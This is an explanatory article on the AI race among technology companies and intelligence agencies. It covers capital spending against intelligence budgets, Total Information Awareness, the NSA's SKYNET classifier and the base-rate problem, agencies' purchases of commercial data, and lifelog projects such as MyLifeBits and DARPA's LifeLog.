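# The AI race among technology companies and intelligence agencies since the 2010s

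## What is the AI race between technology companies and intelligence agencies?

The AI race is the competition, intense since the mid-2010s, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic build most of the leading systems. Intelligence agencies, which collect and analyse secret or sensitive information for governments, want to use those systems. They include the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, GCHQ in Britain and the Ministry of State Security in China. Agencies have funded AI companies, bought from them and spied on them, and some of the companies have quarrelled with their own governments over the terms.

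"The AI race" covers three separate contests with different competitors and goals. Technology companies and intelligence agencies seldom compete with each other, although the phrase suggests that they do. No agency is trying to win customers from ChatGPT, for example, and Google loses nothing when the CIA reads a foreign cable faster. Much confusion about the subject comes from treating evidence about one contest as evidence about another.

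### Three contests under one name

Technology companies compete with one another for users, talent, chips and capital. They reach most of their users through assistants, such as Apple's Siri and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which take requests in ordinary language and answer them or act on them. Current assistants run on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The same general model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a contract. Companies now also sell agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. To compete for talent, leading firms hire researchers away from one another with pay packages worth millions of dollars.

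States, above all the United States and China, compete for military and intelligence advantage. An intelligence service with better AI might translate intercepted calls sooner, find a missile launcher in satellite images that no analyst had time to open, or break into a network through a flaw its owner hasn't noticed. Commentators often call this competition an arms race, a contest in which each rival builds up its capabilities because it fears the other's build-up or wants to outdo it. Scholars dispute whether the label fits AI.

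The relationship between a state and the companies on its territory is closer to bargaining than to racing. The state brings money, legal power and secret data, and the companies bring models and the engineers who understand them. They negotiate over price, access and what the state may do with a model once it has one.

Actions in one contest affect the others. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities. Anthropic was both complaining about commercial rivals and warning about foreign intelligence services.

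### Four roles a company can have towards an agency

Technology companies can be suppliers to intelligence agencies. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon's cloud division a contract, reportedly worth $600 million, to provide computing for the US intelligence agencies.

The race can take the form of an investment. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund that the CIA helped set up in 1999, put money into a small mapping company named Keyhole. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned its software into Google Earth.

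Technology companies can be a source of data for intelligence agencies. Under Section 702, a provision of US surveillance law, agencies compel US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Google and Microsoft both receive such demands.

A technology company can also be a target of espionage. In October 2013, the *Washington Post* reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and GCHQ were secretly tapping the links between Google's data centres.

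Google appears in three of those four examples, so one company can have several roles, but claims about each role need different evidence. A cloud contract does not prove that an agency can read the files of the supplier's other customers, and an In-Q-Tel investment does not prove that the CIA steers a product. Many rumours about the subject present a documented link of one kind as a link of another.

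### Why both sides want the same three inputs

Agencies and companies were collecting large amounts of data well before the current models existed. Some of the earlier work was data mining, the automated search of large data sets for patterns that no one had specified in advance or could find by hand, such as an odd cluster among millions of phone calls. Some concerned the lifelog, a continuous, searchable digital record of one person's activities, communications, places and surroundings. Machine learning greatly expanded what computers could do with this data.

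A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Ordinary programs follow rules that people write, but a language model's numbers are set by training, which starts with them more or less random. The computer takes a stretch of text, uses the model to predict the next word, measures how far the prediction missed, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. It repeats this over trillions of words. Predicting the next line of a contract or a computer program well requires some grasp of grammar, facts and logic, and a model acquires a good deal of all three as its predictions improve. More data gives the model more to learn from, and more computing power allows a larger model and more rounds of adjustment. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that the error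 falls smoothly but slowly as developers add data and computing power, with ten times the computing power cutting it by only about a tenth. Developers therefore want ever larger data centres, as well as a third input, the fairly small number of people who know how to run training on that scale without wasting computing power.

Intelligence agencies hold intercepted communications and satellite images that no company can lawfully gather. Technology companies have most of the chips and, because they pay far more than governments do, most of the AI specialists.

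### Timeline

- October 2011: Apple launches Siri on the iPhone 4S and brings a voice assistant to a mass market.
- June 2013: Newspapers publish the first of Snowden's documents, on how the NSA collects data from US internet companies.
- April 2017: The Pentagon founds Project Maven to find people and objects in drone video; Google, a contractor, decides in June 2018 not to renew.
- July 2017: China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
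- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2024: OpenAI removes the blanket ban on military use from its usage policies.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a month after a similar award to OpenAI.
- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models.
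- March 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a company from defence work, after a dispute over permitted uses.
- October 2026: The four US technology companies that spend most on data centres and other capital projects confirm plans for more than $700 billion in the year, and the US government publishes its intelligence budget totals.

### How much each side spends

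The two October 2026 announcements allow a comparison of scale, provided that one keeps in view what each figure counts.

The usual measure of the race among companies is capital spending, which is money for long-lasting assets, here mostly chips, servers and the buildings that house them. The technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the forecasts that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta gave investors for calendar 2026 and got $720–740 billion. His tally is a blog post, but other sources report matching figures for each company. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. International Business Times Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* gives matching ranges for Alphabet and Meta, and cites a *New York Times* estimate that the four are spending roughly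 three times what they spent two years ago.

Congress funds intelligence through two programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for intelligence that serves policymakers, including all of the CIA's work and the strategic work of agencies such as the NSA, while the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that supports military operations. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the NIP, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The MIP received $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). "Department of War" has been the Defense Department's secondary title since September 2025.

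| Spender | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | Planned capital spending, calendar 2026; most of it for the cloud division |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Planned capital spending, calendar 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Planned capital spending, calendar 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Planned capital spending, calendar 2026 |
| The four companies | $720–740 billion | Sum of the above |
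| National Intelligence Program | $78.1 billion | All appropriations, fiscal 2026, including staff and operations |
| Military Intelligence Program | $30.9 billion | All appropriations, fiscal 2026, including staff and operations |
| Published US intelligence budget | $109.0 billion | Sum of the two programmes |

The companies' planned capital spending is between six and seven times the published intelligence budget, and Amazon's alone is twice that budget. The companies' spending roughly tripled in two years, while the intelligence budget rose by less than 3 per cent before inflation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the intelligence budget at $106.3 billion for fiscal 2024, and it reached $109.0 billion in fiscal 2026.

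The companies' capital spending and the intelligence budget cover different things. Capital spending excludes salaries, electricity and most research costs, while the intelligence budget includes all of these, as well as satellites and human spying. This difference makes the comparison understate the companies' lead, but the comparison also overstates it by counting money that doesn't go to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, Fitzgerald assigns $51.1 billion to its cloud division; the rest went to its other businesses, including retail warehouses. The cloud division also serves many customers with no interest in AI.

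Both totals are also incomplete. The total for the four companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, and Oracle, which plans $90–95 billion of capital spending in its 2027 fiscal year. Meta will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas in which it owns only a fifth, so much of their $41 billion cost is not in Meta's accounts. The two government programmes leave out some US intelligence spending. UA.News' *Pentagon announces $30.9bn US military intelligence budget*, which relays the trade publication Breaking Defense, notes that the MIP excludes some drone programmes because intelligence collection is not their primary purpose. The two totals also overlap, because when the CIA pays Amazon for cloud computing, it helps to pay for machines that Amazon has already counted as capital spending.

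None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap of more than $600 billion. An agency that wants a frontier model will find it far easier to buy access to one than to match the spending behind it.

The gap could narrow slightly in relative terms or widen further in 2027. The administration has asked Congress for $81.9 billion for the NIP and, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, $50.0 billion for the MIP, a combined rise of about a fifth. Congress may grant less, as it did in fiscal 2026, when the agencies received $6.5 billion less than they had sought. The companies have also told investors to expect higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Pressure from investors may limit that spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in,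 and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its results, as Chittum reports.

### What secrecy hides

The public can look up what Amazon spent on its cloud division last quarter, but not what the NSA spent last year on AI, or even in total. *IC Budget*, a page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), traces the yearly disclosure of National Intelligence Program (NIP) appropriations to a 2007 law, which adopted a recommendation of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and requires only that one figure. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), which announced the latest request in April 2026, ruled out any further disclosure of classified budget information. The Defense Department has the same policy for the Military Intelligence Program (MIP).

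The congressional intelligence committees receive classified books that justify each programme, but they cannot share the contents. For that reason, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51*, which accompanied the fiscal 2026 authorisation bill, has a classified annex. The public can learn the direction of policy but not the amounts spent. ExecutiveGov describes a Senate bill that would set guidelines for how agencies buy and use AI tools, and a House bill that pairs more investment in AI with wider oversight powers. Any published figure for "US intelligence spending on AI" is therefore an estimate, however precise it looks.

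Agencies also keep secret how well their models work. Companies publish their models' scores on public tests, but an agency that measures how accurately a model transcribes intercepted calls, or how often it mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, has good reason to keep both the test and the result secret. Public scores are a poor substitute because intercepted speech is noisy and full of slang and code words, and the people under surveillance may be trying to deceive listeners.

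When an intelligence analyst follows a false lead from an AI model, the error usually stays classified unless a court case, an official inquiry or a leak exposes it, because describing it could reveal what the agency collects and how. Officials can praise a tool in general terms without that risk, so the public record leans towards success, and a shortage of known failures is weak evidence that the systems work.

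## Why do intelligence agencies want machine learning?

Intelligence agencies want machine learning because they collect far more than their analysts can read. *AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, divides intelligence work into two jobs that policymakers delegate. The first is sensing the world, by recruiting spies, photographing missile sites and intercepting messages. The second is making sense of what comes in. Mobile phones and the internet made sensing much cheaper, but people still had to interpret the results. If an agency intercepted a million minutes of phone calls a day, it would need more than 2,000 linguists working eight-hour shifts just to listen to each call once, without translating any of them.

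After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA struggled to analyse the data it collected. By mid-2002 it was secretly gathering huge amounts of phone and internet data, but it had found no technology that could both take in the data in real time and pick out the important messages, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006).

### From intercept to finished report

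Intelligence work starts with collection. An agency can't keep everything that passes through a cable or in front of a satellite's camera, so it uses classifiers to help choose what to keep. A classifier is a model trained on examples labelled by people to sort items into categories. One might identify calls in Pashto, and another might identify photographs of vehicles. Language models are less useful at this stage because running one on every item would cost too much, but an analyst can use one to turn a plain-language request into search terms in several languages.

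Next, the agency turns speech into text and foreign text into English. Speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, and translation models from sentences paired with their translations. Language models, which agencies have started using since 2023, can use a whole conversation as context, which helps with pronouns, slang and half-finished sentences. But they can also produce a fluent sentence where the recording was unintelligible, and an analyst who sees only the English may not notice.

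Filtering determines which messages an analyst reads. Lists of keywords and phone numbers miss anyone who avoids the listed words and catch many people who use them innocently. A classifier scores each message by how closely it resembles messages that analysts found useful before, but it needs labelled examples for each new subject. A language model can often work from a written description of what the analyst wants.

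Analysts then link people, places and events. Link-analysis software maps who called, met or travelled with whom, and other models estimate whether two spellings of a name belong to one person. Language models can extract names and meetings from written reports, which analysts used to do by hand. In 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used AI in Operation Sable Spear to search unclassified data for companies and people trafficking Chinese fentanyl. *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026) reports that Brian Drake, then the DIA's director of AI, said the work would have been impossible without AI, though this is the agency's own judgement.

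Drafting has changed most since 2023 because language models, unlike the classifiers used to sort reports, can write them. A language model can summarise a hundred documents, propose a first draft and check it for statements the documents don't support. It can also repeat mistakes from earlier steps. If the speech recogniser transcribes a name incorrectly, the filter may drop the call, and the model's draft will leave it out without the analyst knowing that anything is missing.

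### Total Information Awareness

The Pentagon tried to automate much of this work two decades before language models were good enough to help. In October 2001 John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed a system called Total Information Awareness (TIA) to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The September hijackers had bought plane tickets with credit cards, made phone calls and taken flying lessons, and Poindexter believed that software could find such traces before an attack. He wanted TIA to search government databases and privately held records such as card purchases, emails and travel bookings. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and put him in charge.

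DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) argued that analysts had to consider far more information than unaided humans could handle, and that hiring more analysts was not necessarily the solution. DARPA planned a prototype network that would combine translation, database search, pattern recognition and software for discovering links. It said its tests used only intelligence the government had lawfully obtained, or artificial data. It put the cost of joining the tools together at about $54 million over three years. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* gives a planned budget of about $169 million for all the related programmes in 2004 alone.

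By August 2003 the test network had 320 users, among them analysts at the NSA, the CIA and several military commands. Some used it to look for connections in interrogation reports from Guantanamo Bay, and Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, told Government Executive that these users found valuable connections the interrogators had missed. But according to a former official, TIA tools crashed under the load when NSA researchers tried them on their own agency's data.

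Congress had turned against the programme by then. In late 2002 the *New York Times* columnist William Safire attacked the plan to search personal records and reminded readers of Poindexter's Iran-Contra felony convictions, which an appeals court had overturned. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) raised doubts about technical feasibility and privacy. DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name to counter the impression that it was building dossiers on Americans. In July 2003 the press reported that Poindexter's office was studying a market in which analysts could bet on likely terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon forced him out.

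In September 2003 Congress cut off TIA's funding and closed the office. The law, printed in Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), still allowed money for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex described. Agencies could use those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Congress also let DARPA keep eight of the office's projects, five of them on speech and language.

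Documents and officials' accounts show that other parts of TIA continued under new names. According to National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), two main components moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research unit at NSA headquarters. The prototype system that tied TIA's tools together became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools for anticipating attacks, became "Topsail". A Pentagon document on Basketball repeated the wording of the original TIA contract. ARDA kept the test network running as Research Development and Experimental Collaboration, but dropped both a costly effort to build privacy protections and the audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users, according to Government Executive. ARDA also had a similar programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which Congress left alone, according to Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated,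 but NIMD Lives On* (2003).

The common claim that TIA never ended is therefore partly right. Research on some of its components continued under new names, and Congress had allowed for that in the law. The documents don't show that the NSA used TIA tools to eavesdrop inside the United States. Popp thought such use was plausible but said he didn't know. By February 2006, Topsail was losing its funding too.

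### SKYNET and the base-rate problem

Poindexter's plan had a statistical weakness that neither privacy rules nor faster computers would have fixed. Terrorists are so rare that a test searching a large population for them can flag mostly innocent people, even if it is seldom wrong about any one person. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, after the base rate, which is the share of real targets in the population.

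The best public example is the NSA's search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. Its analysts described the search in slides from June 2012, which are part of the Snowden documents and appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). They had seven known couriers' phones to learn from. The software represented each phone by 80 features, such as how often it moved between places, and the analysts searched about 55 million phones for ones that "behave similarly".

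To test a method, the analysts hid one courier's phone, trained the software on the other six and checked how high the hidden phone scored against a random sample of 100,000 phones, whose users they assumed were all innocent. Their first method, which looked for phones close to the average of the known couriers, did badly. They then tried a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from random parts of the data. When set to find half of the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones.

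Even a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent would wrongly flag 99,000 of 55 million phones. The slides don't give the number of real couriers, but if there were 1,000, the classifier would find 500 of them. The NSA would then have 99,500 flagged phones, of which about 0.5 per cent belonged to real targets.

The analysts then added more training examples from phone numbers in intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or about 4,400 phones. The table shows the share of flagged phones that would belong to real targets at each false-alarm rate, for different assumed numbers of targets.

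| Real targets among 55 million phones | Share at a 0.18% false-alarm rate | Share at a 0.008% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Press reports sometimes mixed up the two rates. SiliconANGLE (2016) paired 99,000 with the 0.008 per cent rate, while Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) correctly paired it with 0.18 per cent. Both wrote of 55 million people, but the NSA was counting phone identifiers, and one person may have several.

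The rates themselves are shaky. Seven couriers are too few to show reliably what share of all couriers the method would find. Some of the random phones may have belonged to real targets, which would make the false-alarm rate look worse than it was. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whom Ars Technica quoted in the 2016 article that made the criticism widely known, called the NSA's use of the method "ridiculously optimistic". He still considered random forests a good algorithm, as he told SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*

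### When a flag is only a lead

Defenders of such systems usually argue that analysts use flags to decide where to look, not to settle anyone's guilt. The NSA's documents give this some support, as another set of slides from The Intercept shows automated analysis followed by "analytic triage". The software looked for habits such as taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards and switching the phone off often. These might interest an analyst but would prove little.

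Ars Technica's headline, which the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* reproduces, went further than the evidence. The slides don't connect a high score to a drone strike. The article relied partly on a 2014 remark by a former director of both the NSA and the CIA that "we kill people based on metadata". That remark supports a general worry about phone records but doesn't show what the NSA did with this classifier. The slides are also old, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that outsiders don't know whether the agency refined the method or dropped it.

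Whether the defence holds depends first on how many flags the analysts have to check. At one hour each, 99,500 flags would take a single analyst about 50 working years, while the 500 highest-scoring phones would take about three months. The NSA's analysts looked at the top 500 and found that the agency was already targeting 21 of them. A random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one such phone on average. The classifier was therefore far better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA, but this doesn't establish that their owners were couriers or explain the other 479.

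Analysts also need evidence independent of the flag. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov attributes the score to his reporting trips to conflict areas. The NSA's analysts knew where he worked and put it on the slide, along with his number from TIDE, the US government's database of suspected terrorists. An analyst who checked the flag against TIDE would have found a match, even if his entry there was based on the same travels and contacts that produced the score.

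The defence is weakest when a flag has consequences before anyone checks it. If an agency starts listening to a person's calls or adds them to a watchlist because of a mistaken score, the error harms that person even if an analyst later clears them.

### Data that anyone can buy

Agencies can also buy data about people they have no warrant to watch. Phone apps and advertising companies gather location histories and other details, and data brokers sell them. The US government calls this commercially available information. Machine learning makes it more useful because software can combine data sets that look harmless separately, and often identify people in records the seller had anonymized. According to The Record, former CIA deputy director Michael Morell said the agency would keep some of this information in a safe if it had been collected by traditional methods.

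In 2021 the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, asked a panel of outside advisers to study the purchases. The panel finished its report in January 2022 (ODNI Senior Advisory Group, 2022), and the government released a partly declassified version in June 2023 after a freedom-of-information request (EPIC, *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases*, 2023). The advisers found that the agencies did not know how much of this data they were buying or what they did with it. They recommended that the agencies catalogue their purchases, set common standards for them, and write stricter guidance for sensitive data.

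The advisers mainly objected that agency rules treated Americans' location records as public because brokers sold them openly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain one person's long-term location records from a phone company, yet brokers sell the same kind of information about millions of Americans. The advisers offered no independent legal analysis, but they argued that "publicly available" no longer meant "not sensitive".

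The Defense Intelligence Agency received worldwide phone location data in which the seller had not marked the American phones, so it moved the US locations into a separate database that staff could search only with special approval. The agency gave that approval five times in two and a half years. The example shows that internal limits can restrain searches, but the agency set those limits itself and already had the data when staff asked for approval.

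In May 2024 ODNI published a framework that set common minimum standards but left each agency some flexibility (ODNI, *Commercially Available Information*). In its accompanying statement, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that better analytic tools can make a collection of seemingly harmless data intrusive. The policy tracker *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* reports that a signed policy requiring assessment, approval and reporting later replaced the framework, and that ODNI amended this policy in February 2025. The tracker does not establish whether every agency follows it. ODNI declassified a new report on the subject in September 2026.

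At a Senate hearing in March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau still buys commercial data and said the data had produced valuable intelligence, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. DIA director James Adams said his agency's purchases were lawful but would not say whether it still buys Americans' location data. A bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would stop the government from buying sensitive data that it would otherwise need legal process to obtain. A House intelligence bill has the narrower aim of stopping defence agencies from buying the same data twice, according to Bill Sponsor.

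Stored data can also attract other spies, as the advisers warned. In late 2026 hackers broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse open sources, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Dnews' *Νέα κυβερνοεπίθεση σε CIA και το Γραφείο του Διευθυντή των Εθνικών Πληροφοριών*. Such systems can hold data from brokers, but officials did not say what the hackers obtained.

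### Language models in daily analysis

By 2026 US agencies were using language models in ordinary analysis. All 18 US intelligence agencies have Osiris, a CIA-built tool that summarises large amounts of material from public sources, according to Collins, who draws on a 2025 paper by Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA official. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI had produced an intelligence report without human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes his prediction that within two years all of the agency's analytic platforms would have "AI co-workers". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that these would draft assessments, check findings and look for trends, while people would still make the important decisions. Ellis also said the CIA had tested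 300 AI projects in the previous year, including some in translation and data processing.

The only sources for these claims are the CIA and its former officials. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder reports the subject of the automated report, who read it, or whether anyone checked its accuracy. The CIA could have run 300 projects and found most of the tools useless, so the count measures only activity. None of these accounts includes measurements of time saved or error rates. In a useful test, experienced analysts would grade reports without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and would count the false statements and important omissions in each.

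Agencies are expanding their use of AI without waiting for published results of that kind. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, argued in June 2026 that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency had to move fast, according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the intelligence agencies the same month to buy AI more quickly, and that the NSA planned to open an AI centre as part of a reorganisation starting in October.

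Ratcliffe said that the CIA would correct its course as it went, which requires analysts to notice errors. This is harder when a model writes many summaries. If it wrote 10,000 a day and made a serious mistake in 1 per cent of them, analysts would receive 100 misleading summaries daily. To find them, analysts would have to read the original documents, which the summaries were meant to make unnecessary.

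## What did the lifelog research programmes do, and how are they linked to assistants?

While Poindexter was developing Total Information Awareness (TIA) to search millions of people's records, researchers were working on lifelogs, which individuals would keep and search for themselves. Microsoft built MyLifeBits, and DARPA planned LifeLog, which is now best known for a rumour that Facebook secretly continued it. A third project, CALO, aimed to build an assistant that would learn from an office worker's email, meetings and calendar, and Siri came out of that project.

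### MyLifeBits

Gordon Bell, an engineer known for designing minicomputers, wanted to stop keeping paper. At Microsoft's research division he set out to digitise his articles, letters, photographs and bills, and in late 2001 he and his colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder began writing software to manage the files. Their paper *MyLifeBits* (2006) describes how the software soon began to record his activity as well. It saved every web page he visited and all his chat messages and telephone calls, and it logged his mouse and keyboard activity. By November 2005 the archive held about 245,000 items and took up 108 gigabytes. Some 1,300 videos filled more than half of that space, while the text of 97,000 emails needed only 0.3 gigabytes.

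The team also collected pictures from SenseCam, a pager-sized camera that hung from the wearer's neck. *Passive Capture and Ensuing Issues for a Personal Lifetime Store* (Gemmell, Williams and colleagues, 2004) describes what triggered the camera. It took a picture if the light doubled or halved within a second, because the wearer had probably walked into another room. Movement and the body heat of someone nearby could also trigger it. About half of the pictures triggered by movement were blurred at first. The researchers then made the camera wait until it was turning by less than 20 degrees a second, and the blurred share fell below 10 per cent.

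Bell could search for words, but the designers relied heavily on metadata, which is information about an item such as its date, sender or place. MyLifeBits kept this in a database that could link items from the same time. For example, a user might have looked at a house on the web while talking to an estate agent, but months later be unable to think of any useful search words. The user could look up the agent, find the call and list the web pages open at the time.

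Organising the material was harder than collecting it. Bell first named more than 30,000 items and sorted them into about 1,500 folders, but this became unmanageable as the collection grew. Search removed much of the need for folders, but photographs have no text to search, and the software could not recognise what was in them. Someone had to record who appeared in each picture, and Gemmell and colleagues conceded that this made the user a filing clerk. Bell also forgot what he had. The most popular feature was a screensaver that showed random photos and video clips, most of which nobody would otherwise have looked for.

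Bell, Gemmell and Lueder listed further problems in *Challenges in Using Lifetime Personal Information Stores* (2004). Software could not yet index recorded speech reliably, and future programs might not open old files. Much of a personal record also belongs partly to other people. For example, an employer might own the records of a working day and want them deleted when the employee left the job.

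Nearly all the evidence on how well MyLifeBits worked comes from the people who built it. They compared it to "an assistant with a perfect memory" and gave examples of successful searches, but their 2006 article does not report how many failed. The project started a field of research. *Introduction to the Sixth Annual Lifelog Search Challenge, LSC'23* (Gurrin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) dates active work on searching lifelogs from MyLifeBits. Steve Hodges, who led SenseCam's development at Microsoft, now helps organise the field's main competition.

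### DARPA's LifeLog

In May 2003 DARPA invited companies and universities to propose a lifelog that would also interpret what it recorded. The Kurzweil Library's *A Spy Machine of DARPA's Dreams* (2003), a summary of a Wired News article, named MyLifeBits as a similar effort already under way.

DARPA's *LifeLog* (2003), the notice inviting proposals, described a system that would use wearable cameras, microphones, GPS receivers and medical sensors to capture what a user saw, heard and did, along with the user's physical condition. Software would collect emails, calendar entries, online transactions, phone calls and scanned letters. The system would also keep copies of the books, broadcasts and websites the user came across, or at least pointers to them.

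The research problem was to turn the raw data into a description of a life, layer by layer. DARPA did not want anyone to develop new sensors. The first three rows of the table draw on the notice's example of a flight from Washington to Boston. The last two examples are hypothetical.

| Layer | What the software would produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pieces | Short stretches of video, speech or movement, each with a label | Walking, standing, riding |
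| Events and states | Changes, and the conditions between them | Taking a taxi; being at home |
| Threads and episodes | Events joined into a story with a beginning and an end | The 8:30 flight to Boston |
| Patterns | Routines, habits and relationships | A monthly trip to see the same client |
| Intentions | Preferences, plans and goals | Winning the client's next contract |

Combining sources would make the job easier. GPS readings alone might not show why someone had gone to an airport, but a calendar entry reading "going to Boston" would explain the trip.

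LifeLog's stated purpose was to support "a broad spectrum of associates/assistants". An assistant with information about its user's routines and goals could act on a vague request, or before being asked. The blog post *Flashback: DARPA's LifeLog program* (2009) reproduces the longer pamphlet that accompanied the notice. The pamphlet mentions personal, medical and financial assistants, but limits the first stage to a searchable multimedia diary.

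DARPA expected to fund up to four teams for 18 months and to test their systems on a trip to Washington, with at least three users from each team if possible. The main measures were the fraction of events that the software detected and classified correctly, and the fraction that fitted none of its existing categories.

The notice appeared while Congress was already arguing about TIA. Military.com's *DARPA wants your life indexable and searchable* (2003) reported that LifeLog looked like one more speculative research project, but that Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, warned it could become "TIA cubed". Other critics feared that private companies would gain powerful software for analysing behaviour, according to KDnuggets' *Pentagon's LifeLog project* (2003). DARPA answered that it would not use LifeLog for clandestine surveillance and that the project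 was unconnected to TIA.

Different DARPA offices ran the two projects. LifeLog's developers were to be its first users, but their cameras and microphones would also have recorded everyone they met. DARPA later told researchers to get people's permission before recording them. The original notice had required bidders to address privacy during development, but it left how a finished LifeLog would enforce privacy to optional later work.

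On 4 February 2004, Wired News reported that DARPA had dropped LifeLog in late January. A spokeswoman gave "a change in priorities" as the only reason. Many accounts blame the privacy criticism. This is plausible because Congress had closed Poindexter's office four months earlier, but DARPA did not confirm it.

LifeLog ended too early to leave much technology behind. Later in 2004, the DARPA office that had run it invited proposals for the *Advanced Soldier Sensor Information System and Technology (ASSIST)*, which was to help soldiers record and report what they saw on patrol. ASSIST is a more likely successor than any commercial product, although a shared office and a similar aim don't prove that it continued LifeLog's work.

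### Did Facebook continue LifeLog?

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook, as Thefacebook, at Harvard on 4 February 2004. According to a popular theory, the Pentagon found it could not build LifeLog in public, so it handed the idea to a private company whose users would supply the same data voluntarily.

The dates don't match as closely as the theory requires, because DARPA had made its decision before Wired News reported it on 4 February. Even an exact match would be weak evidence, since anyone looking for such coincidences can choose from many companies and government programmes. If 20 company launches and 20 programme closures fell at random within one year, the chance that at least one launch shared a date with a closure would be about two in three.

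Believers also point to personal connections. Peter Thiel, who became Facebook's first outside investor in 2004, co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that took money from the CIA-backed fund In-Q-Tel. James Breyer, whose firm Accel invested in Facebook in 2005, had served on the board of a venture capital association with In-Q-Tel's chief executive. Regina Dugan, DARPA's director from 2009 to 2012, joined Facebook in 2016. These connections are real, but all three people became involved with Facebook after its launch, and none of the connections shows that LifeLog's money, software or researchers were at Harvard in the winter of 2003–04.

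The public record of Facebook's origin is fairly detailed because fellow students sued Zuckerberg, alleging that he had stolen their idea for a college network. He registered the site's address in January 2004, before DARPA's cancellation of LifeLog became public. The site was also far simpler than LifeLog. Members typed in their own details and listed their friends, and the site had no sensors or software for reconstructing their days.

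No public document shows that DARPA founded or funded Facebook. Secret support can't be ruled out completely, but proponents of the theory have offered no direct evidence of it. Douglas Gage, who managed LifeLog, told Vice in 2018 that Facebook had become the real face of "pseudo-LifeLog". He was comparing the personal detail that people now give to companies with what his project would have gathered, and did not claim that Facebook grew out of LifeLog. Facebook also has to answer Section 702 demands, but that is not evidence of who started it.

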